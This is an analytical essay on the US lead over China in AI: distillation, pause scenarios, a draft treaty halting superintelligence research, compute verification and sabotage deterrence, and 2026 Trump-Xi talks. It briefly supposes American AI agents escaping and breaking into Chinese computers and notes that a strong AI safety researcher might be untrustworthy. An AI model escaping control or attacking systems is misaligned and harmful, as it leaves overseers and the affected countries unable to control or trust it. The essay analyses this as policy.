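People usually measure the American lead by how long ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking gap, which is the time China will need to reach today's American level. A government considering a slowdown needs the forward-looking figure, but that figure is a forecast that depends on how much computation and talent China will have.

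Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one score. Up to December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones on this score by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, released that month, scored 152. DeepSeek-V3.2, which a Chinese company had released ten days earlier, scored 145.

Most other estimates are similar. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, put the lead at six to nine months, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American companies were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead, according to Freedom Bunker. The gap can look much smaller when measured by performance instead of time. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index as putting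 the difference in performance between the two countries' top models at 2.7%. But a small difference in test scores can take months to close, especially when both models are near the maximum score.

A late 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, uses an estimate that the United States leads by six to seven months. The author thinks the actual lead is about two months longer, because Epoch dates models by their public release, and American companies often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out.

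### What China gains by following closely

ChinaTalk uses the cycling term "drafting" for what Chinese companies gain from being a few months behind American ones. A cyclist riding close behind the leader meets less wind and can keep up with less effort.

One form of drafting is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, notes that companies often do this legitimately, for example to make a smaller version of their own model. American companies object when competitors do it to their models without permission. Chinese companies can also copy methods that American companies have proven, or learn of them from publications, gossip and spies. They can save money by waiting, because specialised training data and practice tasks often become far cheaper a few months after the leading companies buy them.

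ChinaTalk estimates that without drafting China would be 13 to 14 months behind. Most of the calculation comes from the Institute for Progress, another think tank:

1. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computation for AI as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad.
2. Judging by how abilities have grown with computation in the past, that advantage should give a lead of about 13 months.
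3. Distillation wins back about 6.5 of those months, an estimate that rests partly on experiments DeepSeek did with its R1 model.

That leaves a gap of 6.5 months, close to the one Epoch measured. ChinaTalk's author thinks all forms of drafting together are worth slightly more than distillation alone.

The match with Epoch is weaker evidence than it looks, because a smaller advantage in computation would explain the same gap without any drafting. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so if every doubling adds the same number of months to the lead, each adds about three and a quarter. A fivefold advantage would then give a lead of seven and a half months, which is about what Epoch observes. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project considers a fivefold advantage and expects China to be only three to six months behind. It notes that both countries divide their chips among many companies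 and uses.

However, there is direct evidence that Chinese companies try to copy American models. Wildeford and Bearman report in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that Anthropic traced over 16 million exchanges with its models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies. According to ChinaTalk, one of the three, MiniMax, accounted for about 13 million of these and concentrated on programming by AI agents. A later campaign by Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges. These counts measure the scale of the attempts, but not how many months of progress the companies gained.

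China might instead be close behind the United States because its engineers do more with less computation. ChinaTalk doubts this, since companies with more computation can run more experiments and should find more improvements. Chinese inventions also spread to American companies, so they help both countries.

### A six-month halt with and without drafting

Suppose China is seven months behind the United States and would be 13 months behind without drafting. Suppose also that American companies stop improving their models for six months while Chinese companies continue.

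If China has gained nothing from drafting, it makes six months of progress during the halt and ends up one month behind. The same happens if drafting has helped but old American models remain as useful as new ones would have been. If Chinese companies need new American models to stay ahead of what their own research could produce, they make no progress until that research catches up. It was 13 months behind when the halt began, so after six months it is seven months behind, and the American lead has not changed.

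| How much of China's gain from drafting outlasts the halt | American lead after 6 months | American lead after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| All six months | 1 month | China leads by 5 months |
| Three months | 4 months | China leads by 2 months |
| None | 7 months | 1 month |

Whether the US keeps its lead if it halts alone depends on how long China can benefit from existing American work. During a halt, a Chinese company can keep copying released American models and adopt proven methods it hasn't tried yet. Both help it approach the American level, but to pass that level it has to find out for itself what works. *America First*, a post by mtslive, makes this argument against calling the contest a race. Companies that depend on American models may keep up with them but be unable to take the lead when those models stop improving.

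Programming may be an exception, because a computer can check whether code works. ChinaTalk explains that a Chinese company can train a model on the visible actions of an American one, then improve it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its code passes tests. Since AI research is mostly programming, China may depend least on new American models for the skill that matters most to recursive self-improvement.

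American companies are trying to stop drafting, mainly by hiding the reasoning their models do before they answer. Anthropic says early evidence suggests a 90–99% cut in the data that distillers collect. Outside testers' success in recovering hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models fell from 54% to under 1%. But Anthropic expects attackers to get around its safeguards, and Chinese middlemen resell access to its models. If drafting stopped completely, the lead would grow to 13 months, but each month of a halt would then shorten it by a month. A six-month halt would bring it back to seven months. This matches the bottom row of the table, but it no longer depends on how long old models remain useful.

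### Limits on research and longer waits before release

A government is more likely to slow companies down than to halt them. ChinaTalk considers two ways to do this. The first is to limit by law what goes into research, such as computation or the use of AI to automate the work. ChinaTalk concludes that this would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, because each further step in ability takes several times as much computation as the last. A company that gives up half of its computation therefore loses much less than half of its lead.

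If each doubling of computation adds three and a quarter months to a lead, halving the computation for capability research would in the long run reduce a 13-month lead to about ten months. A law that cut that computation to a tenth, as the AI Futures Project's 5% share might do, would remove about 11 of the 13 months, and drafting could easily eliminate the remaining two. ChinaTalk's conclusion is therefore much more likely to hold for moderate limits than for the strictest proposals.

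Automated research could change these results. Suppose it doubles the speed of progress, and the United States forbids it while China uses it. China would gain a month every month and erase a seven-month lead in seven months. But China would first need models that can do the research, and enough chips to run many copies of them. A shortage of chips may matter more once research is automated than it does now.

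In ChinaTalk's other scenario, American companies keep building at full speed but wait longer before releasing each new model, so Chinese companies have only older models to learn from. In the example above, a six-month delay could push China from seven months behind the best American model to 13. Customers would still see a gap of seven months, because the American models available to them would be six months old. If China's progress did not depend on drafting, the real lead would stay at seven months, but the best American model on sale would be only one month ahead of its Chinese competitor.

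A release delay thus protects the lead better than a limit on research, but it does not slow research. According to ChinaTalk, any sales American companies lost would not necessarily go to Chinese ones. But Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that many users have already moved to cheaper models, including Chinese ones.

Many safety rules would hardly affect a country's lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes disclosure and testing rules as relatively cheap for companies. Even if a long halt would lose the race, that isn't a reason to reject paperwork and tests that take a few weeks.

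### Chips and the rest of China's resources

The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and Amodei wants it to restrict them further. According to *Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China* (2026), he argued in a July 2026 letter that China can make too few chips of its own to build more powerful models than America's without American chips. He added that distillation lets China partly get around the restrictions, since it takes much less computation than training a model from scratch.

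The controls raise costs but do not prevent competition. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that they make computation about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. In 2025 those companies reportedly spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies did, which at the higher price would buy less than a sixth as much computation. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that good Chinese models appear anyway because a country can gather enough chips for a few important training runs more easily than for a whole industry that also has to run experiments and serve customers.

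Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that Chinese hardware was catching up on several technical measures but still faced major bottlenecks. Kyle Chan told a House of Representatives committee in April 2026 that Chinese AI companies, particularly start-ups, were also constrained by scarce capital, alongside the export controls. 80,000 Hours puts the combined revenue of the six leading Chinese AI companies at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

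China has advantages in other resources, but they would be hard to turn into a lead during a slowdown. Qian considers several in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot make up for a shortage of chips. China also trains many researchers, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at American institutions in 2025. It may also have more data on its own citizens, but progress increasingly depends on specialised training data, and China's industry for that data is less developed.

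American policy has not consistently protected the advantage in chips. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Trump administration was easing its ban to let Nvidia sell the H200, an advanced chip, to China. Chinese companies can also rent American chips in foreign data centres. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* argues that the United States probably can't fully stop distillation, so it should cut off the computing power that Chinese companies need for the rest of their training and for serving customers. Sacks's remark that "every month counts" suggests that the United States should not give up any of its lead for safety, but the same reasoning would rule out giving it up for chip sales.

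### Extinction and domination by a rival

Extinction would kill Americans and Chinese alike, whichever country caused it. Domination by a rival would mainly harm the people who lose their independence, and the winner may gain from it. A country can therefore weigh the two dangers differently than humanity as a whole would.

A country with a lead in AI might be able to dominate others through cyberattacks. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* describes a scenario in which China breaks into American banks and erases people's savings. The United States could not retaliate in kind, because China's better AI would also protect its own computers, and nuclear war would be an absurd response. But AI may help defenders more than attackers if defenders can use it to find and fix weaknesses first. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) argues that the danger has been asserted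 more than demonstrated. He asks how a small advantage in a frontier model would outweigh factories, energy, allies and everything else a war requires.

Suppose that slowing down alone lowers the probability of extinction by r but raises the probability that a rival comes to dominate by q. Let h be the harm of domination as a share of the harm of extinction. Slowing down is then the better choice if

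r > q × h.

Suppose r is 10 percentage points and q is 30. If Americans think domination by China would be 80% as bad as extinction, q × h is 24 points, which is more than r, so the United States should keep going. The harm to humanity as a whole may be much smaller, because most people live in neither country and many already have little say in how they are governed. If that harm is 10% as bad as extinction, q × h is only 3 points, and humanity should want the United States to slow down. The United States can therefore rationally run a risk of extinction that humanity should refuse, even though both accept the same probabilities.

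China's government can make the same calculation about domination by the United States, which gives both countries a reason to race.

The main reply is that domination might never end. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* describes Amodei's fear of a "global totalitarian dictatorship" in which the state can see everything anyone does or says. Past dictatorships often fell when soldiers or officials stopped obeying, but a government with automated surveillance and weapons would depend on fewer of them. If such a regime ruled the whole world permanently, h could approach 1 for humanity too. In the example, humanity should agree with the United States once h exceeds one third. For people who count future generations, a century of oppression followed by recovery is far less bad than extinction, but permanent oppression may be nearly as bad.

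This reply does not by itself favour the United States. An American government or company with an overwhelming lead could also become impossible to remove. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Altman names excessive power in the hands of one person or company as one of two major risks, alongside loss of control. The reply supports the objection only if Chinese domination would be more likely, worse or longer-lasting than American domination. Amodei argues that China is already an autocracy with a high-tech surveillance state. That is a strong reason to expect it to govern worse, but weaker evidence that it would try to govern everyone else.

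A Chinese lead might also raise the risk of extinction, if Chinese developers were less careful. They often release their models' weights, and Amodei points out in his letter that it is hard to apply safeguards to such models or monitor them. But Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese standards officials want AI development monitored because it may go beyond human control. Someone who expects Chinese developers to be less careful should subtract the extra risk from r, which makes slowing down alone less attractive for both the country and humanity.

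### Whether the added danger exceeds the safety gained

By September 2026 Amodei no longer thought that competition with China ruled out any slowdown. In a passage that Qian quotes, he writes that democracies can slow down by as much as they are ahead, but that if they slow down by more than that, Chinese projects that have not slowed down will overtake them.

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of safety work, but he puts the American lead at rarely more than six to 12 months. If China doesn't slow down, the United States could provide at most about one year by slowing down alone, and would then have no lead left. To get more time, it needs tighter controls, an agreement with China, or the kind of dependence on American models that ChinaTalk describes. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Amodei underestimates the lead, especially how hard it would be for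 China to push the frontier much further once it has caught up. He considers the danger from China manageable and not a strong objection to a pause.

Critics on the other side think even Amodei's limited slowdown gives away too much. House Speaker Mike Johnson has said, according to Global Times, that the United States would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium. The Washington Examiner's *America’s AI doomers are doing Beijing’s work* accuses supporters of a slowdown of serving Chinese interests. But a slowdown that benefits China doesn't have to harm the United States, since both countries gain when the risk of extinction falls.

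Companies have their own reasons to stress the threat from China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument to 2018, when Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind. The companies' interests are a reason to check their claims about the lead against independent measurements such as Epoch's.

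Others expect any slowdown to collapse. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told Global Times that no company would slow down, because each wants the others to slow down while it keeps going. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, though short, show that his claim is too strong. Qian, whose doubt is about governments, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies they supported implied that more was always better. A government that has not decided how large a lead it needs can always put off slowing down until its lead is larger. It could avoid this by announcing in advance how much of its lead it would give up, and for what.

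A comfortable lead might also make cooperation easier. Noahpinion expects China to be more willing to agree on safety if the United States is well ahead. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want a longer lead to gain time and strengthen America's position in negotiations. They are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, so they would prepare for it without committing to it. Chinese state media see efforts to extend the lead as hostile. Tom's Hardware quotes China Daily as saying that Amodei's plan aims "to blunt China's AI advance", although China Daily also wants the two countries to cooperate on dangers that neither can manage alone.

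Other critics think the size of the lead hardly matters. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks why the United States would still control AI that had become powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. Representative Casar cites loss of control as the reason for his bill against superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. If an uncontrollable system would kill everyone, the country that built it first would gain nothing.

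That is a strong reason not to build the system, but it does not show that one country can prevent the disaster by stopping. If China built the same system seven months later, stopping would only have delayed everyone's death by seven months. Stopping alone therefore saves lives in the long run only if China cannot build the system without American models, or if somebody uses the delay to make the system controllable or to persuade China to stop too.

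## Agreements between countries and how they could be enforced

If the United States and China slow AI research together, neither has to fear that the other will overtake it. The risk of extinction gives them an unusual reason to try. In most contests over territory or trade, one side's loss is roughly the other's gain, but an AI system that kills everyone leaves no winner. Each government therefore gains if the other holds back, and may also gain by holding back itself. An agreement can still fail if a country can continue in secret with little to lose.

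Suppose that extinction counts as a loss of 100 to each country, and that both have agreed to stop. One of them could win an advantage worth 10 by secretly continuing, but its project would add five percentage points to the risk of extinction, which costs it 5. It gains 5 if nobody finds out. If the other country finds out in time, it stops the project and imposes sanctions that cost the cheater 5. When this happens with probability p, cheating is worth

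(1 − p) × 5 − p × 5 = 5 − 10p,

so it pays only if p is below one half.

Whether a government gains by cheating depends on how much risk it believes its own project adds. If it thinks the project adds 12 percentage points to the risk of extinction, it expects to lose by cheating even if nobody is watching. If it thinks the project adds only one point, the other country has to catch it more than 64% of the time to deter it. Fear of extinction can therefore sustain an agreement without inspectors only if every government fears its own research, so the governments that doubt the danger most need the closest monitoring.

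The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a secret biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Russia admitted the programme's existence only in 1992.

### A draft treaty to halt the most dangerous research

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty centred on verification. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded and Soares leads. Their treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades, but would leave most existing AI in use.

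The United States and China would join first and form an Executive Council. A technical body under the council would track chips, inspect training and propose changes to the rules. Other countries could join, and those that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. Scher and colleagues want worldwide membership because a halt by the United States and China alone would probably last only a couple of years before others caught up. Taiwan, which makes most AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear plants under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

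The treaty would limit the number of operations that go into training a model:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| More than 10^23 of further training on a model from before the treaty | Banned |

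The ban starts at a tenth of the computation at which the EU presumes a systemic risk, and a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the ban's threshold by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not improve them much. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit abilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. The technical body could make exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine.

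To enforce these limits, governments would have 120 days to move every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At top speed, they need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so an unregistered group that small could not easily break the ban. Countries would update their chip registers at least every 90 days and announce transfers 14 days ahead. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors confirmed their destruction, because a country could otherwise report working chips as scrap.

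The treaty would also ban research that makes general AI systems more capable or that helps people evade inspection. Members would respond to violations first with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, they could disrupt the offending project by other means.

Both countries on the council have a veto, so a training run that needs approval cannot start unless both agree. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can lower a threshold immediately, but the earlier, looser limit returns after thirty days unless both countries accept the change.

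### Why a fixed limit gets weaker

A fixed limit on computation allows better models each year as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A treaty would have to lower its limits at the same rate to keep the best permitted model from improving.

| Years after signing | Training limit, in operations | Largest group of chips outside inspection, in H100s |
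|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.2 |

Within three years, inspectors would have to track individual chips. Soon after that, they would have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible. If the treaty instead left the limit at 10^24 operations, then after a little over four years a permitted training run would achieve what takes 10^26 operations at the start.

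They conclude that the treaty must also restrict the research that makes training more efficient. If restrictions cut the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.3-fold, the hundredfold loss would take more than 17 years instead of four. But nobody knows how much a ban would slow this research, and progress can be uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the necessary computation about sevenfold by itself. Another such invention, or a form of AI that needed few chips, could make the limits obsolete before anyone could change them.

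### Objections to the treaty

The research ban is the part of the agreement that Scher and colleagues like least. They say such bans are normally a bad idea, and they accept that theirs may have to be fairly broad within AI. A method that makes a medical model more accurate may also make a general model more capable, so the ban would stop some useful work. They defend it by arguing that a limit on computation alone would eventually fail. That argument is convincing if the halt has to last for decades, but much less so for a pause of a year or two, when the limit could be lowered instead.

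Another objection, made by Amodei, is that the world should pause later, when researchers have more dangerous systems to study. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can tell in advance when a dangerous ability will appear. They also want the halt to come before anyone trains a model that could automate much of AI research, because once such a model exists, inspectors would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones.

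That condition may no longer hold. Anthropic's AI systems now complete about a quarter of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, a single frontier developer could use its chips to do the work of at least millions of top researchers. The draft treaty bans such research, but its rules on chips mainly concern training. An agreement signed now would need stricter checks on permitted models than the draft describes.

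Some people hope a short pause would be enough because AI could do the safety research itself. Scher and colleagues call this an irresponsible gamble. An early system might be too weak to solve the problem, a stronger one might be untrustworthy, and researchers might not be able to tell which they had. Automated safety research could still shorten a halt without replacing it, since people could check the results before deciding whether to lift the restrictions.

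The treaty would give governments lists of chips, records of training and a reason to watch researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers, but they think the present course poses a far greater risk of authoritarian rule, because a handful of people could end up controlling a superintelligence. But they also believe nobody knows how to control one, which weakens this argument. The argument is stronger for less capable systems, which a government or company could control and use for surveillance. The treaty would not remove that danger, because it would leave today's systems in use.

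Critics could also call the treaty too lenient because it lets countries keep their chips. A data centre with 100,000 H100s running at half speed could exceed the 10^24 limit in under six hours and reach 10^26 in a little over three weeks, so other countries would have very little time to respond if a government expelled the inspectors. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could extend that time to a decade or more, but the world would lose the AI services that depend on the chips. Scher and colleagues chose to rely on inspection instead, and they say they may not have found the best balance.

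### How inspectors could check compliance

Verification starts with finding the AI chips. Very few companies can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors can compare factory output with sales and registers. They can also look for data centres on satellite images, examine electricity use and question suppliers. Chips sold years ago are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues would search for these too, because even a small share of the world's chips could be enough for a secret project.

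A large violation would be much harder to hide than a small one. With 1,000 H100s at half their top speed, a secret project could pass the 10^24 limit in about three and a half weeks. The chips would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices and use roughly 1.5 megawatts, little enough to hide in an ordinary factory. But the resulting model would be no larger than many that already exist. Training at 10^26 operations within three months would take about 26,000 chips, more than $800 million and around 40 megawatts. The low limit therefore gives inspectors some room for error, as long as training methods don't improve much.

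Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can visit, count them and compare serial numbers with the register. Seals and cameras can show whether anyone has moved equipment between visits. All this is possible today. Access is the harder problem, because a visit that reassures one government may also reveal the other's commercial or military secrets to it. The draft treaty would let inspectors read data only under supervision and forbid them to take any storage device away.

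Inspectors also have to find out what the chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, suggested a method in 2023. A developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training and gives inspectors the code and data. The inspectors choose some intervals at random and repeat the training for those intervals on a computer they trust. If their result closely matches the next saved copy, the developer probably did what it declared. If a developer falsified five of 100 intervals, inspectors who repeated 20 of the 100 would have a 68% chance of finding at least one false one, which would be enough to deter cheating in the example at the start of this section.

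This check works only for declared training, so inspectors must also account for the rest of the chips' time. Training usually requires many chips to exchange large amounts of data, whereas serving customers often needs fewer connections between chips, so inspectors could measure or limit that traffic. But in reinforcement learning, much of the computation is used to generate attempts at a task, which can look like ordinary customer use. An automated researcher writing code all day would be even harder to distinguish from customer use.

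| What inspectors need to do | Methods they could use now | Methods still in development |
|---|---|---|
| Find the chips | Sales records, satellites, electricity use, informants | Chips that reliably report their location |
| Inspect data centres | Visits, serial numbers, seals, cameras | Ways to protect secrets during close inspection |
| Check what chips do | Supervised review of code and data, limits on connections | Records made by the chip that its owner cannot falsify |
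| Find banned research | Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence work | Ways to spot small experiments |

Timing a chip's replies can already help to show where it is. If it answers a trusted computer within ten milliseconds, it cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. An owner could still tamper with the chip or refuse to install the software this check requires, so Scher and colleagues would begin with inspectors who have constant physical access. They hope tamper-resistant chips will later reduce the need for visits and allow more uses.

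Banned research would be the easiest treaty violation to hide, since developing a new idea may take only a few people and a small experiment. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to such research, few enough for inspectors to interview. Inspectors could also notice an unapproved method when a developer used it in a larger training run, but not if a country kept the idea secret until it was ready to break the treaty.

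### Deterrence by sabotage

Countries might also restrain one another without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and former Scale AI head Alexandr Wang argue that a state close to overwhelming power through AI would threaten its rivals' survival, so they would sabotage its project before it succeeded. If every state expects this, none gains by trying. The paper calls this arrangement "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and argues that it already roughly describes relations between the leading powers.

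The threat would escalate in steps. A state could spy on the project, then secretly corrupt its training or disable its equipment. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and finally bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments explain these steps to one another in advance, put data centres far from cities, and make projects easier to observe so that nobody attacks a harmless one.

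Stopping a dangerous AI project differs from nuclear deterrence in timing. A government that retaliates for a nuclear attack knows that the attack has happened, whereas a government trying to stop an AI project would have to act before the danger arrived. It would need to know which project was close to success and how close. Satellites can detect large data centres but not improvements in training methods. If automated research sped progress up tenfold, which Chan and colleagues think possible, a project would make two and a half years' progress at today's pace during the three months a government might need to confirm its suspicions and prepare an attack.

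AI companies are easy to spy on at present, which supports Hendrycks and colleagues' case for deterrence but makes deterrence depend on poor security. A company that protects its models from theft, as Anthropic is doing during its delay, may also hide what a rival government would need to see before deciding not to attack.

The other main objection to enforcing an agreement by sabotage or military attack is the risk of escalation. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly developed, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010 without starting a war, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. Similar sabotage would probably delay an AI project rather than end it, especially if the developer kept copies of its model elsewhere. Bombing an American or Chinese data centre would do more damage and could start a war between nuclear powers.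 A government that doubted its rival would take that risk might build the system anyway.

The more states that are able to attack AI projects, the more likely it is that one of them will mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one and attack it. This is the unilateralist's curse again, except that the hasty act is attacking research rather than doing it.

The draft treaty ultimately relies on a similar threat, but inspections come first, and its members agree in advance on what counts as a violation. Sabotage without a treaty requires less trust. Governments may fall back on it if talks fail, but its rules are least clear when a government must decide quickly.

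### Earlier agreements on weapons and the ozone layer

Scher and colleagues cite past treaties to show that countries have accepted similar measures before, not to prove that the measures would work for AI. For example, a 1974 treaty limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the great powers scrapped dozens of warships to meet its limits.

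The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed. In 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous nuclear activities. Under his plan, no country could veto punishment for a violation, and the United States would destroy its bombs only once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

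Countries negotiating over AI could face the same dispute about who moves first, since the leader wants proof before it gives anything up and the follower suspects that the leader is buying time. But in 1946 only the United States had the atomic bomb, whereas American and Chinese AI models are months apart, which should make it easier for both countries to stop on the same day. The draft treaty keeps the vetoes that Baruch wanted to abolish, which makes it easier to sign but means that either member of the council could use its veto to protect itself.

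The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Its inspectors count material, seal containers and install cameras, and these methods would also work for chips. The agency treats about 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as enough for a bomb, and that amount stays fixed. But the computation needed for a given AI ability falls threefold a year. If the uranium needed for a bomb fell at that rate, 100 grams would be enough after five years.

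Nuclear inspectors also missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq, which they discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War, although part of it was at sites they had been visiting. The International Atomic Energy Agency later gained wider powers to look beyond declared facilities. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and later tested a bomb, while India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. The treaty still gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states low. An agreement on superintelligence would have to meet a higher standard if, as Scher and colleagues believe, a single failure could kill everyone.

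The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a good precedent for inspection between open rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles within four years and watched each other do it. American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors beside one in Utah, to check what left the factories. The same method would suit a chip factory but not a laboratory, because a trained model is a file that someone can copy and send elsewhere, and destroying one copy proves nothing about the others. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile and withdrew in 2019.

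The Montreal Protocol, also from 1987, phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and every country has ratified it. Its members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside the agreement, which gave outsiders a reason to join. A ban on selling chips to non-members would work similarly. Members can also tighten existing limits for all members by a two-thirds vote, without new ratification. An AI treaty whose limits lose force every year would need a similar rule, but the draft lets either superpower block a lasting change.

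The protocol also succeeded for reasons that don't apply to AI. Industry soon had substitutes for the chemicals, and the American government expected cuts to be worth far more to Americans than they cost, even if no other country joined. Cheating could also be detected in the atmosphere, which isn't true of secret AI training. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of a banned gas, which they later traced largely to eastern China, and emissions fell again soon afterwards.

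### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks but have not announced any limit on research. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a separate channel for reporting incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The announcement gave no starting date for the channel, and it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would share (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026).

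Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents escaped and broke into Chinese computers, Washington could warn Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. That would be useful even if research continued at full speed, as Trump intended. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said after the summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and that a country in the lead should not open up its technology to its rival. The second remark is a particular problem for a treaty, because close inspection requires that openness.

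In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet, quotes his speech in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Shared tests would help both countries recognise the same dangers, but would not require either to stop when it found one.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). According to the official Chinese account, Xi called for AI to always remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that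 use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

That understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It is also vague, and Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could give a single approval for a whole operation. The Chinese account mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons, so the new understanding seems to extend that agreement. A rule about who orders a strike also would not slow the research that produces more capable models.

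Trump went further on 20 November, when he told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because superintelligence might be "too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes this as a significant change for a president who had resisted regulation, but reports that nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain, when negotiations would start or how the rules would apply. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA. He could hold both positions if he wants a deal between two governments without an international authority, which is close to how the draft treaty's council would work.

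Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. Under the draft treaty, the two countries would control chips together to keep them out of secret projects. The United States now controls chips partly to keep China behind, so Beijing has reason to suspect that a request to count its chips has the same purpose. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

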